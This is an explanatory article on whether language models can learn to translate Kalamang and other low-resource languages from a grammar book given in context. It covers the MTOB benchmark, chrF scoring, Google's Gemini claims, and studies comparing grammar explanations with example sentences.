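# Learning a new language from a grammar book in context: what it shows about skills a model acquires after training

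## What does it mean for a model to learn a skill after training?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Since 2023, researchers have tested such models by giving them a grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences for a language that was almost certainly absent from their training data, then asking for translations. The best-known case is Kalamang, a language of eastern Indonesia with fewer than 200 speakers. If a model can translate Kalamang with the book but not without it, then it can do something while using the book that it could not do when its training ended. It is harder to say what this ability is, and the answer depends on a few terms that are easy to confuse.

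### Training, weights and context

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of building a model. The model predicts each next piece of text in a very large corpus, and every error leads to a small adjustment of its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, had 175 billion weights. Developers often follow pretraining with fine-tuning, which changes the weights again through further training on a smaller, more specific set of data. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports that fine-tuning typically uses thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for a single task.

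Once training stops, the model's weights are "frozen", as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) puts it, and no conversation alters them. The context does change from one request to the next. It is all the text given to the model for its answer: the instruction, any examples, any documents, and the conversation so far. The context window limits its length. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so Brown and colleagues could fit 10 to 100 worked examples in it. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model that researchers later tested on Kalamang, takes a million tokens. That is enough for a whole grammar book, which is a large part of why researchers could run the test.

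In-context learning means doing a task better because of material in the context, with no change to the weights. For instance, Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 the definition of a made-up word and asked it to use the word in a sentence. They called a test "few-shot" when the context included some examples of the task, and "zero-shot" when it included only the instruction. A model that needs the material in its context can still do the task, just as a person who needs the recipe open can still cook the dish. Some people object to calling this "learning", because the improvement disappears when the material is removed. The more interesting question is how much of the performance comes from the material and how much from what the model already knew.

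### Recall, combination and acquisition

Suppose someone gives a model two blunt emails, each with a polite rewrite, and then a third blunt email. The model returns a polite version of the third. This is recall, because the model could already write politely and the examples only indicated which of its skills to use.

Suppose someone pastes in next month's train timetable and asks which train reaches Leeds before noon. The model learned to read timetables during training, and it applies that skill to the new times.

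The third case is acquisition. For example, a family has invented a card game with peculiar rules for which card beats which, and someone gives the model the rules and asks who wins a particular hand. The model has no earlier hands to copy, so it has to follow a procedure that, until then, only that family had used.

All three look the same from outside because in each case the answers improve as the context gets richer. Brown and colleagues noted this problem in 2020 and said they could not tell which was happening in GPT-3. They described a spectrum from test items just like those in the training data, through familiar tasks in an unfamiliar format, to a skill learned "entirely de novo". They considered made-up words a good candidate for the de novo end, but thought the model must have learned translation in pretraining. They were testing languages that GPT-3 had seen, so their view of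 translation does not settle what happens with a language the model has not seen. Later theories of in-context learning draw a similar distinction. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) separates recognising a task from learning how its inputs map to its outputs.

The model could already do everything that following the card game's rules requires: comparing numbers, keeping track of whose turn it is and applying "if this, then that". Acquisition is therefore, to some extent, combination with more parts. The same goes for people, and Brown and colleagues remarked that it is not even clear what humans learn from scratch. A workable test is to call it acquisition if the context supplied the procedure, and combination if it supplied facts to feed into a procedure the model already had. The border is still blurry, but the test is good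 enough to sort most experiments.

Learning Kalamang from a grammar book could fall under any of the three. A model that had seen Kalamang on the web might only need the book as a reminder. A model that had not could look up each word in the word list and arrange the results into sensible English, which takes new facts and an existing skill in English. Or it could take a rule from the grammar, such as the one for marking the object of a verb, and apply it to a sentence unlike any of the examples, which is the only case where the model would be using a method it had lacked.

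AI safety researchers care whether a model learned a skill in training or from its context because developers test models for dangerous abilities before release. A skill that a model gains from its context during use may not have been present when it was trained and tested.

### Why a language with almost no written record

Most skills can't be used to test whether a model can learn after training, because the training data is so large that it probably contains them already. Some languages are an exception. NLP News' *True Zero-shot MT* (machine translation) notes that people speak around 7,000 languages and that researchers have found web data for just over 1,500. The other 5,500 or so have little or no presence online. Researchers could train a new model and leave one language out of its training data, but many abilities appear only in very large models, which cost too much to train just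 for an experiment. It is easier to find a language that existing models weren't trained on.

Such a language also tends to have suitable teaching material. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that more than half of the world's languages have both a dictionary and a grammar, even though few have much text. The grammar is normally a reference grammar, a linguist's systematic description of the language written for other linguists. Unlike a textbook, it has no exercises or easy first chapter, and it uses a lot of technical vocabulary. Eline Visser's grammar of Kalamang is about 500 pages long. *Speaking of Language* (Schneider and Anastasopoulos, 2026) compares a model working from such a book to a person learning a second language with no teacher and no speakers to talk to.

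Two kinds of material sit side by side in a book like this. One is explanation. Visser's grammar explains, for example, that the ending *-et* turns *leng*, "village", into *lenget*, "villager". The other is parallel sentences, which are sentences paired with their translations, and in a reference grammar these usually carry a gloss, a label under each part of a word that gives its meaning or its grammatical role. Here is one from the Kalamang book:

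| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalamang | bal | se | sor=at | koraru |
| Gloss | dog | IAM | fish=OBJ | bite |

The translation is "The dog has bitten the fish." OBJ marks the fish as the object, and IAM (for "iamitive") marks something that has already happened, a bit like "already" in English. From this one line, a careful reader can learn four pieces of vocabulary, the object ending *=at*, and the fact that the verb comes last. None of this requires a prose explanation, so a model might learn from the examples and ignore the explanations.

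### What a sound test needs

When a model translates better with the book, the improvement counts as evidence of learning only if four conditions hold: the language was absent from training, the context contains enough information to translate it, the same model has been tested without the material, and the model could not have scored well in some easier way than by learning the language.

Absence from the training data is hard to establish because developers seldom disclose exactly what their models trained on. One way around this is to invent the material. For *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 1,899 tasks for testing what models learn from context, experts invented material such as the legal system of a fictional country, altered real facts, or chose very obscure or very recent ones. With a real language, the case for absence has to rest on how little text exists.

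If the context lacks something essential, we learn little about the model when it fails. Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026) found an example of this almost by accident in *Do Rule-Based Tools Help LLMs Translate Endangered Uralic Languages*. For four endangered languages of Russia, they added dictionary entries and grammatical analyses of each word to the prompt. For Erzya, a linguist accepted none of the model's 68 English translations without this help and 11 with it. For Udmurt, the number accepted stayed at 4. The Udmurt dictionary had no English translations, so the prompt gave the grammar of each word but not its English meaning.

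The simplest and most informative check is to compare performance with and without the material. Dou and colleagues found that the success rate on CL-bench tasks was below 1 percent without the context, while ten models given the context averaged 17.2 percent. Without the first result, the second could be explained by what the models already knew.

The remaining possibility is that the model takes shortcuts, such as recognizing words from languages it already knows. *Smotrom tvoja pa ander drogoj verden! Resurrecting Dead Pidgin with Generative Models* (2025) describes an experiment with Russenorsk, an extinct trade language that mixed Russian and Norwegian. With no dictionary, rules or examples, the model scored 33 to 40 out of 100 when translating out of Russenorsk, presumably because many of the words look like Russian or Norwegian ones. The risk is smaller with Kalamang, which has no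 close relatives with many speakers, but it isn't zero. One Kalamang test sentence asks about a fibre boat belonging to the grandfather of someone named Dian, and it contains the borrowed word *fiber*. In the test by Aycock and colleagues, the model without any material picked out the loanword and the name and made up the rest, producing "The fiber is wet, is it Dian's fault?"

### Scoring a translation

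That last output is clearly wrong, but it would still score above zero on an automatic metric. Most studies of this kind use chrF or chrF++, which run from 0 to 100 and measure how much a translation overlaps with a reference, a translation known to be correct.

For chrF, a program cuts both texts into every possible run of 1 character, then of 2, and so on up to 6, usually ignoring spaces. Precision is the share of the runs in the model's output that also occur in the reference. Recall is the share of the runs in the reference that also occur in the output. The program averages each over the six lengths, giving P and R, and combines them into an F-score:

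F = (1 + β²) × P × R ÷ (β² × P + R)

The number β sets how much more recall counts than precision. It is usually 2, which gives recall double weight and makes the formula 5PR ÷ (4P + R). Multiplying the result by 100 gives the score.

Take the reference "He is sick" and suppose that a model produces "He is not sick". Leaving out the spaces, the program compares *Heissick* with *Heisnotsick*:

| Length of run | Runs in output | Runs in reference | Shared | Precision | Recall |
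|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 8 | 8 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | | | 0.337 | 0.487 |

So F = (5 × 0.337 × 0.487) ÷ (4 × 0.337 + 0.487), or about 0.447, and the chrF score is 44.7, even though the translation reverses the meaning. The double weight on recall raises the score, because an extra "not" lowers precision more than recall. With equal weights the score would be 39.8.

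Popović (2017), in *CHRF++*, wondered whether chrF might be too generous to some bad translations, and tried adding whole words to the count. The version that worked best, chrF++, averages in single words and pairs of neighbouring words alongside the six character lengths, which also makes it more sensitive to word order. The average correlation with human ratings rose modestly, from 0.574 to 0.585. chrF++ doesn't fix the sick man example, where the score rises to 51.0 because all three words of the reference appear in the output.

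chrF and chrF++ give low scores, but not zero, to translations that have nothing to do with the source. For a Moksha sentence meaning "His chin trembled", the model that Chelombitko and Hämäläinen tested produced, without help, "The sun is setting." Each English sentence has 15 letters. They share 8 single letters and the pairs *is* and *in*, but no longer sequences, so the chrF score is 11.3. chrF++ also compares words, and because the sentences have none in common, it lowers the score to 8.5. The score isn't zero because English sentences have a lot of letters in common. Chelombitko and Hämäläinen relied on a linguist's reading of the translations instead, but for a different reason. Their only reference was a free literary translation, and a score against it mainly rewards agreement with that translator's wording.

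Low scores on Kalamang call for the same caution. Aycock and colleagues report that Gemini 1.5 Flash, given no material, scored 12.7 chrF++ from Kalamang into English, yet the outputs they examined were fluent English with little or no connection to the source. Small differences between higher scores also need care. They cite a finding that two systems must differ by about 3 chrF points before more than 90 percent of people would agree on which is better.

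## How does the Kalamang test work, and how well do models do?

The Kalamang test is called Machine Translation from One Book (MTOB). Garrett Tanzer and four colleagues published it in 2023 with the permission of the Kalamang-speaking community. One of the four, Eline Visser, wrote the grammar.

For each test sentence, the model is given all or part of the grammar, a word list and some parallel sentences, followed by the sentence to translate. Aycock and colleagues count 3,813 entries in the word list and 1,239 glossed examples in the grammar. About 375 more sentence pairs are supplied separately from the book. There are 50 test sentences for translating from English into Kalamang and 50 for the opposite direction. The model starts afresh with each one and is given all the material again, but none of the sentences it has already translated.

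The wording of the prompt also matters, because a cautious model given no material might reply only that it doesn't know Kalamang, which would leave nothing to score. Aycock and colleagues tell the model not to give this reply, to guess if it has to, and to put the translation on the first line.

Two scores "with the book" can come from very different amounts of text. The context windows of the 2023 models were too short for the whole grammar, so Tanzer's team picked out passages that shared strings of letters with the test sentence, as *Back to School* (Hus and Anastasopoulos, 2024) explains. Later researchers have used anything from a medium-sized version of about 50,000 tokens (*SIEVE*, 2026) to a text of 484,000 tokens (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, *Cartridges*, 2025).

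### Translating one sentence by hand

The task involves translating sentences like "The dog has bitten the fish" into Kalamang. This example comes from the grammar book and is not a test item.

You start with the word list, which gives you *bal* for "dog", *sor* for "fish" and *koraru* for "bite". Then you need the grammar. Kalamang speakers don't have to mark a noun as definite, so both cases of "the" drop out. "Has bitten" calls for the marker *se* after the subject, and the fish, as the object, takes the ending *=at* and becomes *sorat*. Finally, the verb moves to the end:

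*Bal se sorat koraru.*

That took three lookups and four decisions that a list of words could not settle.

If you were translating from Kalamang into English, you would see only those four words, with no gloss and nothing to mark where an ending begins. You would have to recognise that *sorat* is *sor* with something attached. You would also have to make choices in English that the Kalamang leaves open, such as whether to write "the dog" or "a dog". Models are already good at making these choices because they write fluent English.

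Another of the book's examples is harder to translate. *Bal se sorat na ma se nani koyet* means "The dog ate the fish, after he ate." The verb "consume" appears as both *na* and *nani*, so looking up one form may not lead you to the other. The pronoun *ma* could mean "he" or "she". The last word, *koyet*, literally means "finish", but seems to be translated here only as "after". No single step is very difficult, but the model has to find the few relevant lines in hundreds of pages and apply them all at once.

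### Google's claim

In February 2024 Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose context window could hold the whole grammar. Pichai and Hassabis, in *Our next-generation model*, wrote that the model, given a grammar manual, could translate into Kalamang "at a similar level to a person learning from the same content". Machel Reid, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told Gartenberg (2024), in *What is a long context window?*, that the model can't translate into Kalamang if you simply ask it to, and that its context held example sentences as well as the manual. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left out the example sentences when he described the result as language learning "from a single grammar book", as quoted in Slator's *Google AI Chief Touts Ultra Low Resource Machine Translation in Gemini 1.5*.

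*Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) reports the scores behind this claim. For translation into Kalamang, the best model of 2023 had a chrF score of 45.8, the human learner 57.0 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 59.1. Shaw and colleagues got nearly the same score, 59.0, when they ran Gemini themselves. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which has a similarly long context window, scored 17.4 with no material and came close to Gemini with all of it, scoring 58.2 in their fullest set of results.

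Google's claim covers only one direction, though. For translation into English, Computer Weekly's *Google claims AI advances with Gemini LLM* reports that Dean gave ratings of 4.36 for Gemini and 5.52 for the human learner, on a scale up to 6. The human did clearly better, even though the model's fluent English ought to help it most in this direction.

### More of the book, but not always better translations

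Other developers soon began to use MTOB, mainly to show how well their models handle very long texts. Meta's web page for *Llama 4*, a family of models released in April 2025, lists scores with half the book and with the whole book. The page doesn't name the metric, but MTOB scores are usually in chrF. When translating into Kalamang, *Llama 4 Maverick*, the stronger model, scored 54.0 with half the book and 50.8 with the whole book. Into English, it scored 46.4 and 46.7. The smaller *Llama 4 Scout* went from 42.2 to 39.7 into Kalamang, and from 36.6 to 36.3 into English. Scout's context window of 10 million tokens is large enough to hold the whole book.

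It seems odd that a student would do worse after reading the second half. *MiniMax-01* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company MiniMax, has the same comparison for several other models. There, half the book comes to about 81,000 tokens and the whole book to about 133,000, in each case with the 375 sentence pairs. These are the chrF scores into Kalamang, with Meta's figures added:

| Model | No material | Half the book | Whole book | Change from half to whole |
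|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 16.8 | 53.7 | 57.9 | +4.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.2 | 49.5 | 53.3 | +3.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.2 | 53.6 | 55.7 | +2.0 |
| MiniMax-Text-01 | 6.0 | 51.7 | 51.6 | −0.1 |
| Qwen-Long | 16.6 | 48.5 | 45.9 | −2.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | not given | 42.2 | 39.7 | −2.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | not given | 54.0 | 50.8 | −3.2 |

Adding the second half raised the scores of three models, lowered those of three others, and left one unchanged, for an average gain of about 0.2 points. The first half and the sentence pairs together raised the scores of the five models that MiniMax tested by 32 to 46 points.

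Some of this is probably noise, since 50 sentences is a small sample. But there's also good reason to think that some models have trouble using a long text, most clearly Qwen-Long. For translation into English, *MiniMax-01* uses BLEURT, a score from a neural network trained to imitate human ratings. Qwen-Long scored 30.1 with no material, 53.1 with half the book and 32.2 with all of it. Since half the book was enough to reach 53.1, the most likely explanation for the drop is that the model could no longer find or use what it needed. Aycock and colleagues similarly suggest that relevant examples become harder to pick out as the context grows.

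The choice of pages in the model's context also matters. Eyuboglu and colleagues trained a compressed stand-in for the full text, using a small Llama model. When translating into English, the model did about as well with this stand-in as with a hand-picked part of the book in its context, and 11.0 chrF points better than with the book's first 130,000 tokens. The hand-picked part must therefore have beaten the first 130,000 tokens by roughly 11 points, which suggests that good selection helps this model more than length.

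Both Gemini models and Claude did better when the second half of the grammar was included, so the Llama 4 result doesn't mean that half is useless. The result does show that an MTOB score partly measures how well a model handles long documents, which is a different skill from learning a language. Because both conditions include the sentence pairs, these scores don't show whether the models were learning from Visser's explanations at all.

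A search found no Kalamang scores for the leading models of 2026. Researchers still use the test. *SIEVE*, for example, uses it to evaluate a method of training a text's contents into a model's weights. The scores above come from models at least a year and a half old, and today's best models may well do better.

### How fair is the comparison with a person?

The human learner in Google's comparison was Tanzer. NLP News reports that he read the grammar for more than ten hours and then translated the test sentences over several weeks. He could consult the parallel sentences and the internet as he worked. Aycock and colleagues raise several objections to this comparison, not all of which favour the same side.

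Garrett Tanzer may have learned from the test itself. If he worked out a construction in one sentence, he could use it in the next, while the model translates each sentence without having seen the others. Reading the genuine Kalamang in the test could also have helped him write his own. This would have raised his score, which would make it more impressive that Gemini matched it. On the other hand, the "person learning from the same content" was only Tanzer, who wasn't fluent in Kalamang. Another learner might have scored 50 or 65, so we can't tell how typical his score is.

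The small number of test sentences also limits the comparison. Shaw and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in their scores by scoring a thousand random samples of the test sentences. GPT-4.1's score was 58.2, with a standard deviation of 3.0 points. Gemini's lead over Tanzer was only 2.1 points, which isn't enough to say that Gemini was better, so Google was right to claim only "a similar level". But a test this small could also miss a real difference of several points in either direction.

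The human ratings have a different problem. A sceptic quoted by Slator asked, "Aren't there only 200 people who could say whether the translation was any good?" According to Aycock and colleagues, the human learner rated both his own translations and the model's. He could have recognised his own wording. If he had misunderstood a point of grammar while translating, he would probably have misunderstood it again while rating, and marked down a model that got it right. Both would favour the human, so the real gap may be smaller than the one between his 5.52 and the model's 4.36. The chrF scores don't have this problem, since a program calculates them.

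However, chrF gives little weight to word order. In the sentence about the dog and the fish, if you get every word right but leave the verb where English has it, you write *Bal se koraru sorat*. That scores 59.1, which happens to be exactly Gemini's average. If you also forget the object ending, you write *Bal se koraru sor* and score 49.8, which is still higher than the average of the best model of 2023. On a short sentence, someone who chose the right words and ignored nearly all the grammar could score about as well as these models.

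Still, the objection is weaker than it looks. Choosing the right words is part of the task, and when Aycock and colleagues had a program replace each English word with its closest match in the word list, it scored only 18.9 on chrF++. chrF also partly measures word order, because its runs of characters cross from one word into the next. Moving the verb lowered the chrF score by 41 points. chrF++, which Aycock and colleagues prefer, is no stricter here. The sentence with the misplaced verb scores 61.0 on it, slightly higher than on chrF, because all four words are correct.

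Tanzer and Gemini were both scored with chrF, so the metric distorts the comparison only if they made different kinds of mistakes, which they may have. A model can copy spellings from its context perfectly, while a person who has spent ten hours on the grammar might be better at word order. In that case, chrF would overstate how well Gemini translates compared with Tanzer.

The test sentences are also short and easy. To see how easy, Aycock and colleagues used Google Translate to put them into Dutch, German, French and Spanish, then had Gemini 1.5 Flash translate between those languages and English with no help. It scored 67.1 on chrF++ from German into English. Its best score from Kalamang into English, with all the help they could give it, was 46.6, so it had plenty of room to improve even on simple sentences. Easy sentences can also make two learners look more alike than they are, because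 a learner who has understood the harder grammar gets little chance to show it.

Shaw and colleagues ran a tougher comparison with Kanuri, a language spoken by about 9.7 million people, mostly in and around northeast Nigeria. Kanuri is a less clean test of learning from nothing because Google Translate already supports it, but the sentences were longer and closer to everyday use, on subjects such as what to wear when operating a grass cutter. A linguist with no significant knowledge of Kanuri translated 102 of them using a dictionary and a 373-page grammar. GPT-4.1 translated the same sentences twice using the dictionary, once with the whole grammar and once with only the grammar's example sentences.

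The linguist's chrF score was 19.3. GPT-4.1 scored 17.7 and 19.2, about a third of what it had scored on Kalamang. Even on simple sentences from a Kanuri handbook, it scored no more than 32.6.

This time, native speakers compared each translation with one by another native speaker, without knowing which was which, and chose the one that sounded more natural. To check the meaning, native speakers translated both versions back into English, and an English speaker chose the one closer to the original. On Shaw and colleagues' scale, 100 means the judges chose each version equally often. The linguist scored 11.5 for fluency and 26.9 for meaning. GPT-4.1 did best when given only the example sentences, scoring 15.4 and 28.9. The model and the linguist again scored about the same, and both scored far below native speakers.

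## Do models learn from the grammar or from the example sentences?

GPT-4.1 translated Kanuri slightly better without the grammar's explanations. Aycock and colleagues had reported a similar result for Kalamang in 2024. They tested the parts of the Kalamang grammar separately to find out which ones a model uses, and concluded that nearly all of the benefit comes from the example sentences.

### Splitting the Kalamang book

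They sorted the book into two parts. One contains the example sentences with their glosses and translations, along with words and phrases that Visser translates. The other contains everything else, mostly prose about how the language works, and makes up about four fifths of the text. They then had Gemini 1.5 Flash translate using each part alone and both together. They merged MTOB's two sets of 50 test sentences, so the model translated 100 sentences in each direction.

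The scores are in chrF++. The last column is the share of distinct Kalamang words in the test that appear in the material.

| Material in the context | Length in tokens | Into Kalamang | Into English | Kalamang test words covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 | 0% |
| Explanations only | 81,270 | 22.6 | 27.5 | 35.0% |
| Examples only, as printed | 18,309 | 30.8 | 34.7 | 41.4% |
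| Examples, tidied up, with glosses | 22,686 | 33.7 | 32.8 | 39.3% |
| Examples, tidied up, without glosses | 15,561 | 26.6 | 33.1 | 46.3% |
| Whole book | 99,579 | 34.4 | 34.4 | 45.7% |
| Word list only | 9,011 | 29.1 | 27.9 | 54.3% |
| Five matching examples per word | 852 | 38.9 | 33.4 | 46.3% |

Translations into English scored as well with the examples alone as with the whole book. Translations into Kalamang scored 3.6 points higher with the whole book, but the gap shrank to 0.7 when each example was laid out as a sentence, its gloss and its translation. The 0.7-point comparison slightly favors the examples, because it uses whichever version of them scored best.

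Individual translations illustrate the difference. One test sentence means "After planing, I use the panggut to chop the keel." With the examples, Gemini wrote "After planing, I again cut the keel", and with the whole book, "After I planed, I went to cut the keel." With the explanations alone, it wrote "Desi is already here and she is asking for a drink." Another sentence means that a man has kidney disease. Gemini wrote "He is sick" with the examples and "He/She is not sick" with the whole book. Grammar books often write "he/she" for a pronoun that doesn't show gender, so the model apparently picked up the book's style, but it got the meaning wrong.

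The shortest prompt did best for translation into Kalamang. For each word in the test sentence, a program picked the five examples containing the most similarly spelled words. The resulting prompt was less than 1 percent as long as the whole book and scored 4.5 points higher.

Aycock and colleagues also tested how well a model that can't read explanations could learn to translate from the book's examples. They fine-tuned NLLB, a translation model from Meta that is much smaller than Gemini, on those examples for an hour on a single graphics processor. It scored 34.2 into Kalamang, almost as high as Gemini with the whole book, and 28.6 into English, 5.8 points below Gemini. The examples must therefore contain enough information to reach about 34 into Kalamang without any explanations. But this doesn't show how Gemini reached its own 34, because NLLB learned by changing its weights.

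Fine-tuning worked much less well on Gemini itself. After training on the examples, it scored 20.2 translating into Kalamang and 19.3 into English, lower than the 26.6 and 33.1 it scored with the same sentences in its context.

### How much of this is vocabulary?

If the explanations are useless, it seems odd that, on their own, they at least doubled Gemini's score in both directions.

Aycock and colleagues put this down to vocabulary. You can't explain a language without mentioning its words, and the passage on how *leng* becomes *lenget* teaches a reader both words, whether or not the reader follows the point about endings. To test the idea, they compared 17 settings, each with its own score and its own share of the test vocabulary, and fitted a straight line. For translation into Kalamang, the line through their published figures is roughly

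chrF++ = 14.4 + 0.37 × coverage

where coverage is the percentage in the last column of the table. An extra 10 percentage points of vocabulary goes with an extra 3.7 points of score. R², the share of the variation in scores that the line accounts for, is 0.84 into Kalamang and 0.87 into English. The length of the prompt, which they checked for the whole book and its two parts, predicted nothing.

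The explanations cover 35 percent of the words, so the line predicts a score of about 27, but the actual score was 22.6. The doubling can therefore be explained without grammar, and a prompt with that many Kalamang words would usually have scored higher. Llama 3.1 8B, the weaker model tested, gained even less from the explanations. Its score for translation into Kalamang rose from 2.7 to 3.3 with the explanations and to 9.7 with the examples.

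However, the line is too rough to show that the explanations added nothing beyond the words. It is typically off by about 4 points, more than the 3.6-point difference between the whole book and the examples as printed, so a real benefit of two or three points could easily go undetected. The line also looks better than it is because three of the 17 settings have zero coverage and very low scores. Without them, R² into Kalamang falls to about 0.57. Two rows of the table have the same coverage, 46.3 percent, but scores of 26.6 and 38.9. Apparently it matters a good deal whether the useful words appear in a few well-matched sentences or in more than a thousand assorted ones.

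The effect of the glosses is even harder to explain by vocabulary alone. Adding them to the tidied examples raised Gemini's score for translating into Kalamang by 7.1 points and Llama's by 13.0, even though the measured coverage went down. (It probably went down because glossed text splits words up, so a program searching for *sorat* doesn't match *sor=at*.) A gloss gives grammatical information, as the prose does, but right next to the word it describes. It also shows which Kalamang word goes with which English one, which may be the whole reason it helps, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. So although there is decent evidence that a model gets little from pages of grammatical prose, the evidence that it gets little from grammar itself is much weaker.

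### Nepali, Guarani and two tasks about grammar

To test whether the result was specific to Kalamang, Aycock and colleagues split grammars of Nepali and Guarani in the same way, using 1,012 test sentences for each language. Gemini already knew both languages to some extent. The grammar book made little difference for Nepali. Gemini scored 42.5 when translating into Nepali without the book, and between 41.8 and 42.6 with all or part of it.

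Gemini translated Guarani worse with the grammar book than without it. It scored 26.6 into Guarani with no material, 25.8 with the examples, 22.2 with the whole book and 19.3 with the explanations. The explanations also lowered its score into English by 6.8 points. The Guarani test had ten times as many sentences as the Kalamang test, so noise is an unlikely cause. But Guarani is a different case from Kalamang, because a model that can already translate a language to some extent has less to gain from a grammar, which can still interfere with its translation.

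Translation might also be the wrong test, since a reference grammar's explanations ought to be more useful for questions about the language's structure. Aycock and colleagues tested Gemini on two tasks of this kind. In one, it had to tell a real Kalamang sentence from a copy with some or all of its words in the wrong order. In the other, it had to write the gloss for a Kalamang sentence already divided into word parts.

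The book's explanations didn't help here either. On glossing, the model labelled 40.1 percent of word parts correctly with the whole book, 45.4 percent with the examples alone and only 21.0 percent with the explanations alone. On word order, the examples alone matched or beat the whole book in every version of the test.

Grammar did help in another form. Linguists have built a database called Grambank that describes more than two thousand languages through answers to set questions, such as whether a language has definite articles (English does and Kalamang doesn't). Aycock and colleagues turned the entries for Kalamang and English into a prompt and added it to the examples. This combination gave the best overall result on word order, up to 3 percentage points better than the examples alone and up to 8 better than the whole book. It also gave the best result on glossing, 46.1 percent.

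They conclude that models can use grammatical information if it comes in a useful form and suits the task. That may be right, but the gains are small. The glossing test had only 97 sentences, so an improvement of 0.7 percentage points is a handful of labels. The share of whole words glossed correctly fell from 42.1 to 40.9 percent.

### Other languages and other models

Several other studies have added grammar to prompts that already contained words or example sentences. Hus and Anastasopoulos gave GPT-4-turbo whole grammar books for 16 languages, including Kalamang. Pei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages*, had GPT-4o translate 337 sentences from Manchu, an official language of China's Qing dynasty that is now critically endangered. Court and Elsner (2024), in *Shortcomings of LLMs for Low-Resource Translation*, tested four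 models on 50 Southern Quechua sentences, chosen from one author's language lessons to cover a range of grammatical points. Besides everyday Kanuri sentences, Shaw and colleagues had a second set about health and humanitarian aid.

The table shows the effect of adding the grammar to the words and examples in each study. The Kalamang rows come from Aycock and colleagues' fullest prompts, which also include the word list and the extra sentence pairs. BLEURT, the score that imitates human ratings, runs roughly from 0 to 1 here.

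| Translation | Score | Words and examples | With grammar as well | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Into Kalamang | chrF++ | 40.7 | 43.7 | +3.0 |
| Kalamang into English | chrF++ | 46.6 | 46.1 | −0.5 |
| Into 16 languages, average | chrF++ | 30.3 | 26.7 | −3.6 |
| 16 languages into English, average | chrF++ | 35.7 | 37.5 | +1.8 |
| Manchu into English | chrF | 33.7 | 33.8 | +0.1 |
| Into Kanuri, everyday sentences | chrF | 19.2 | 17.7 | −1.5 |
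| Into Kanuri, humanitarian sentences | chrF | 24.3 | 23.4 | −0.9 |
| Quechua into Spanish, Gemini 1.5 Pro | BLEURT | 0.59 | 0.61 | +0.02 |
| Quechua into Spanish, GPT-4o | BLEURT | 0.59 | 0.57 | −0.02 |

None of these changes is large, and some raise the score while others lower it. Giving the model word meanings makes a much bigger difference. Dictionary entries raised the Manchu score from 21.7 to 32.7. For Quechua, translations of each part of each word raised GPT-3.5's score from 0.19 to 0.44.

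The Manchu and Quechua studies mostly rule out the possibility that grammar explanations help little because the model can't find the relevant passages. Pei and colleagues matched 26 features of Manchu to the passages that explain them, and included only the passages relevant to each sentence in the prompt. Court and Elsner selected passages automatically, then corrected the selection by hand because a program can easily choose the wrong ones. The Quechua ending *-y*, for example, can mean "my", turn a verb into a command or mark an infinitive. Correcting the translations of word parts by hand helped all four models, and raised GPT-3.5's score from 0.44 to 0.56. Correcting the grammar passages raised its score only from 0.23 to 0.24. However, Zhang, Lin and colleagues found in *Read it in Two Steps* that picking out the right rule was a main obstacle in Zhuang, so finding the relevant passage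 may still be a problem for some languages or some books.

Making the model work through the grammar didn't help either. When Pei and colleagues told GPT-4o to label the grammar of every word before translating, its score fell from 33.8 to 33.1, apparently because mistakes in the labels carried over into the translation.

The Manchu result is weaker evidence against grammar than it looks. Pei and colleagues added their materials in a fixed order, so the gain measured for each was only what it added to the earlier ones, and the grammar came near the end. By then the model already had short explanations of the Manchu suffixes, which are also a kind of grammar. These had come in with the dictionary and raised the score by 1.1 points. The fixed order may also explain why examples seem to matter much less in Manchu, where ten well-matched ones added only 1.0 point, than in Kalamang. Examples supply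 words, and the Manchu model already had a good dictionary.

### Reading a language and writing it

In the 16-language study, the effect of the book depended on the direction of translation. Adding it to the words and sentences raised the score for 11 of the 16 languages when translating into English, but for only 3 when translating out of English. With the book, GPT-4-turbo's score for translating Kalamang into English rose from 27.6 to 34.8, while its score for translating English into Kalamang fell from 41.9 to 37.3. For Kimbundu, a language of Angola, the score for translating from English fell from 26.2 to 14.4.

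A likely reason the two directions differ is that it helps a model understand a sentence in the language if it has seen more of the words, and a few hundred pages about the language will contain some of them. But to write a sentence in the language, the model needs the exact forms, and the few sentences that show them can be hard for it to find in a whole book.

Much of the benefit when translating into English may have come from the example sentences in the grammar books, which Hus and Anastasopoulos didn't remove. For six of the 16 languages, the dictionary was too small to be worth including, so the book was a new source of vocabulary. The harm when translating from English may be partly due to the scans, which had mangled tables and stray page numbers. Scores tended to be lower with books whose text GPT-2, an older model, predicted poorly, which is a rough sign of messy text.

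A later experiment found the same split. In *Machine Translation Using Grammar Materials for LLM Post-Correction*, Hus, Krasner and Anastasopoulos (2025) tested GPT-4o-mini on 13 Indigenous languages of Latin America. For each language, they gave it a grammar book, some words and sentences, and a draft translation from a fine-tuned NLLB model. GPT-4o-mini improved on the draft for 11 languages when translating into Spanish, usually by about a point or less, and for 3 when translating from Spanish. They take this to mean that the model can use the grammar to understand a language better but not to write it. But they didn't run the test without the grammar, and a model that writes good Spanish can improve a clumsy Spanish draft without knowing anything about the other language.

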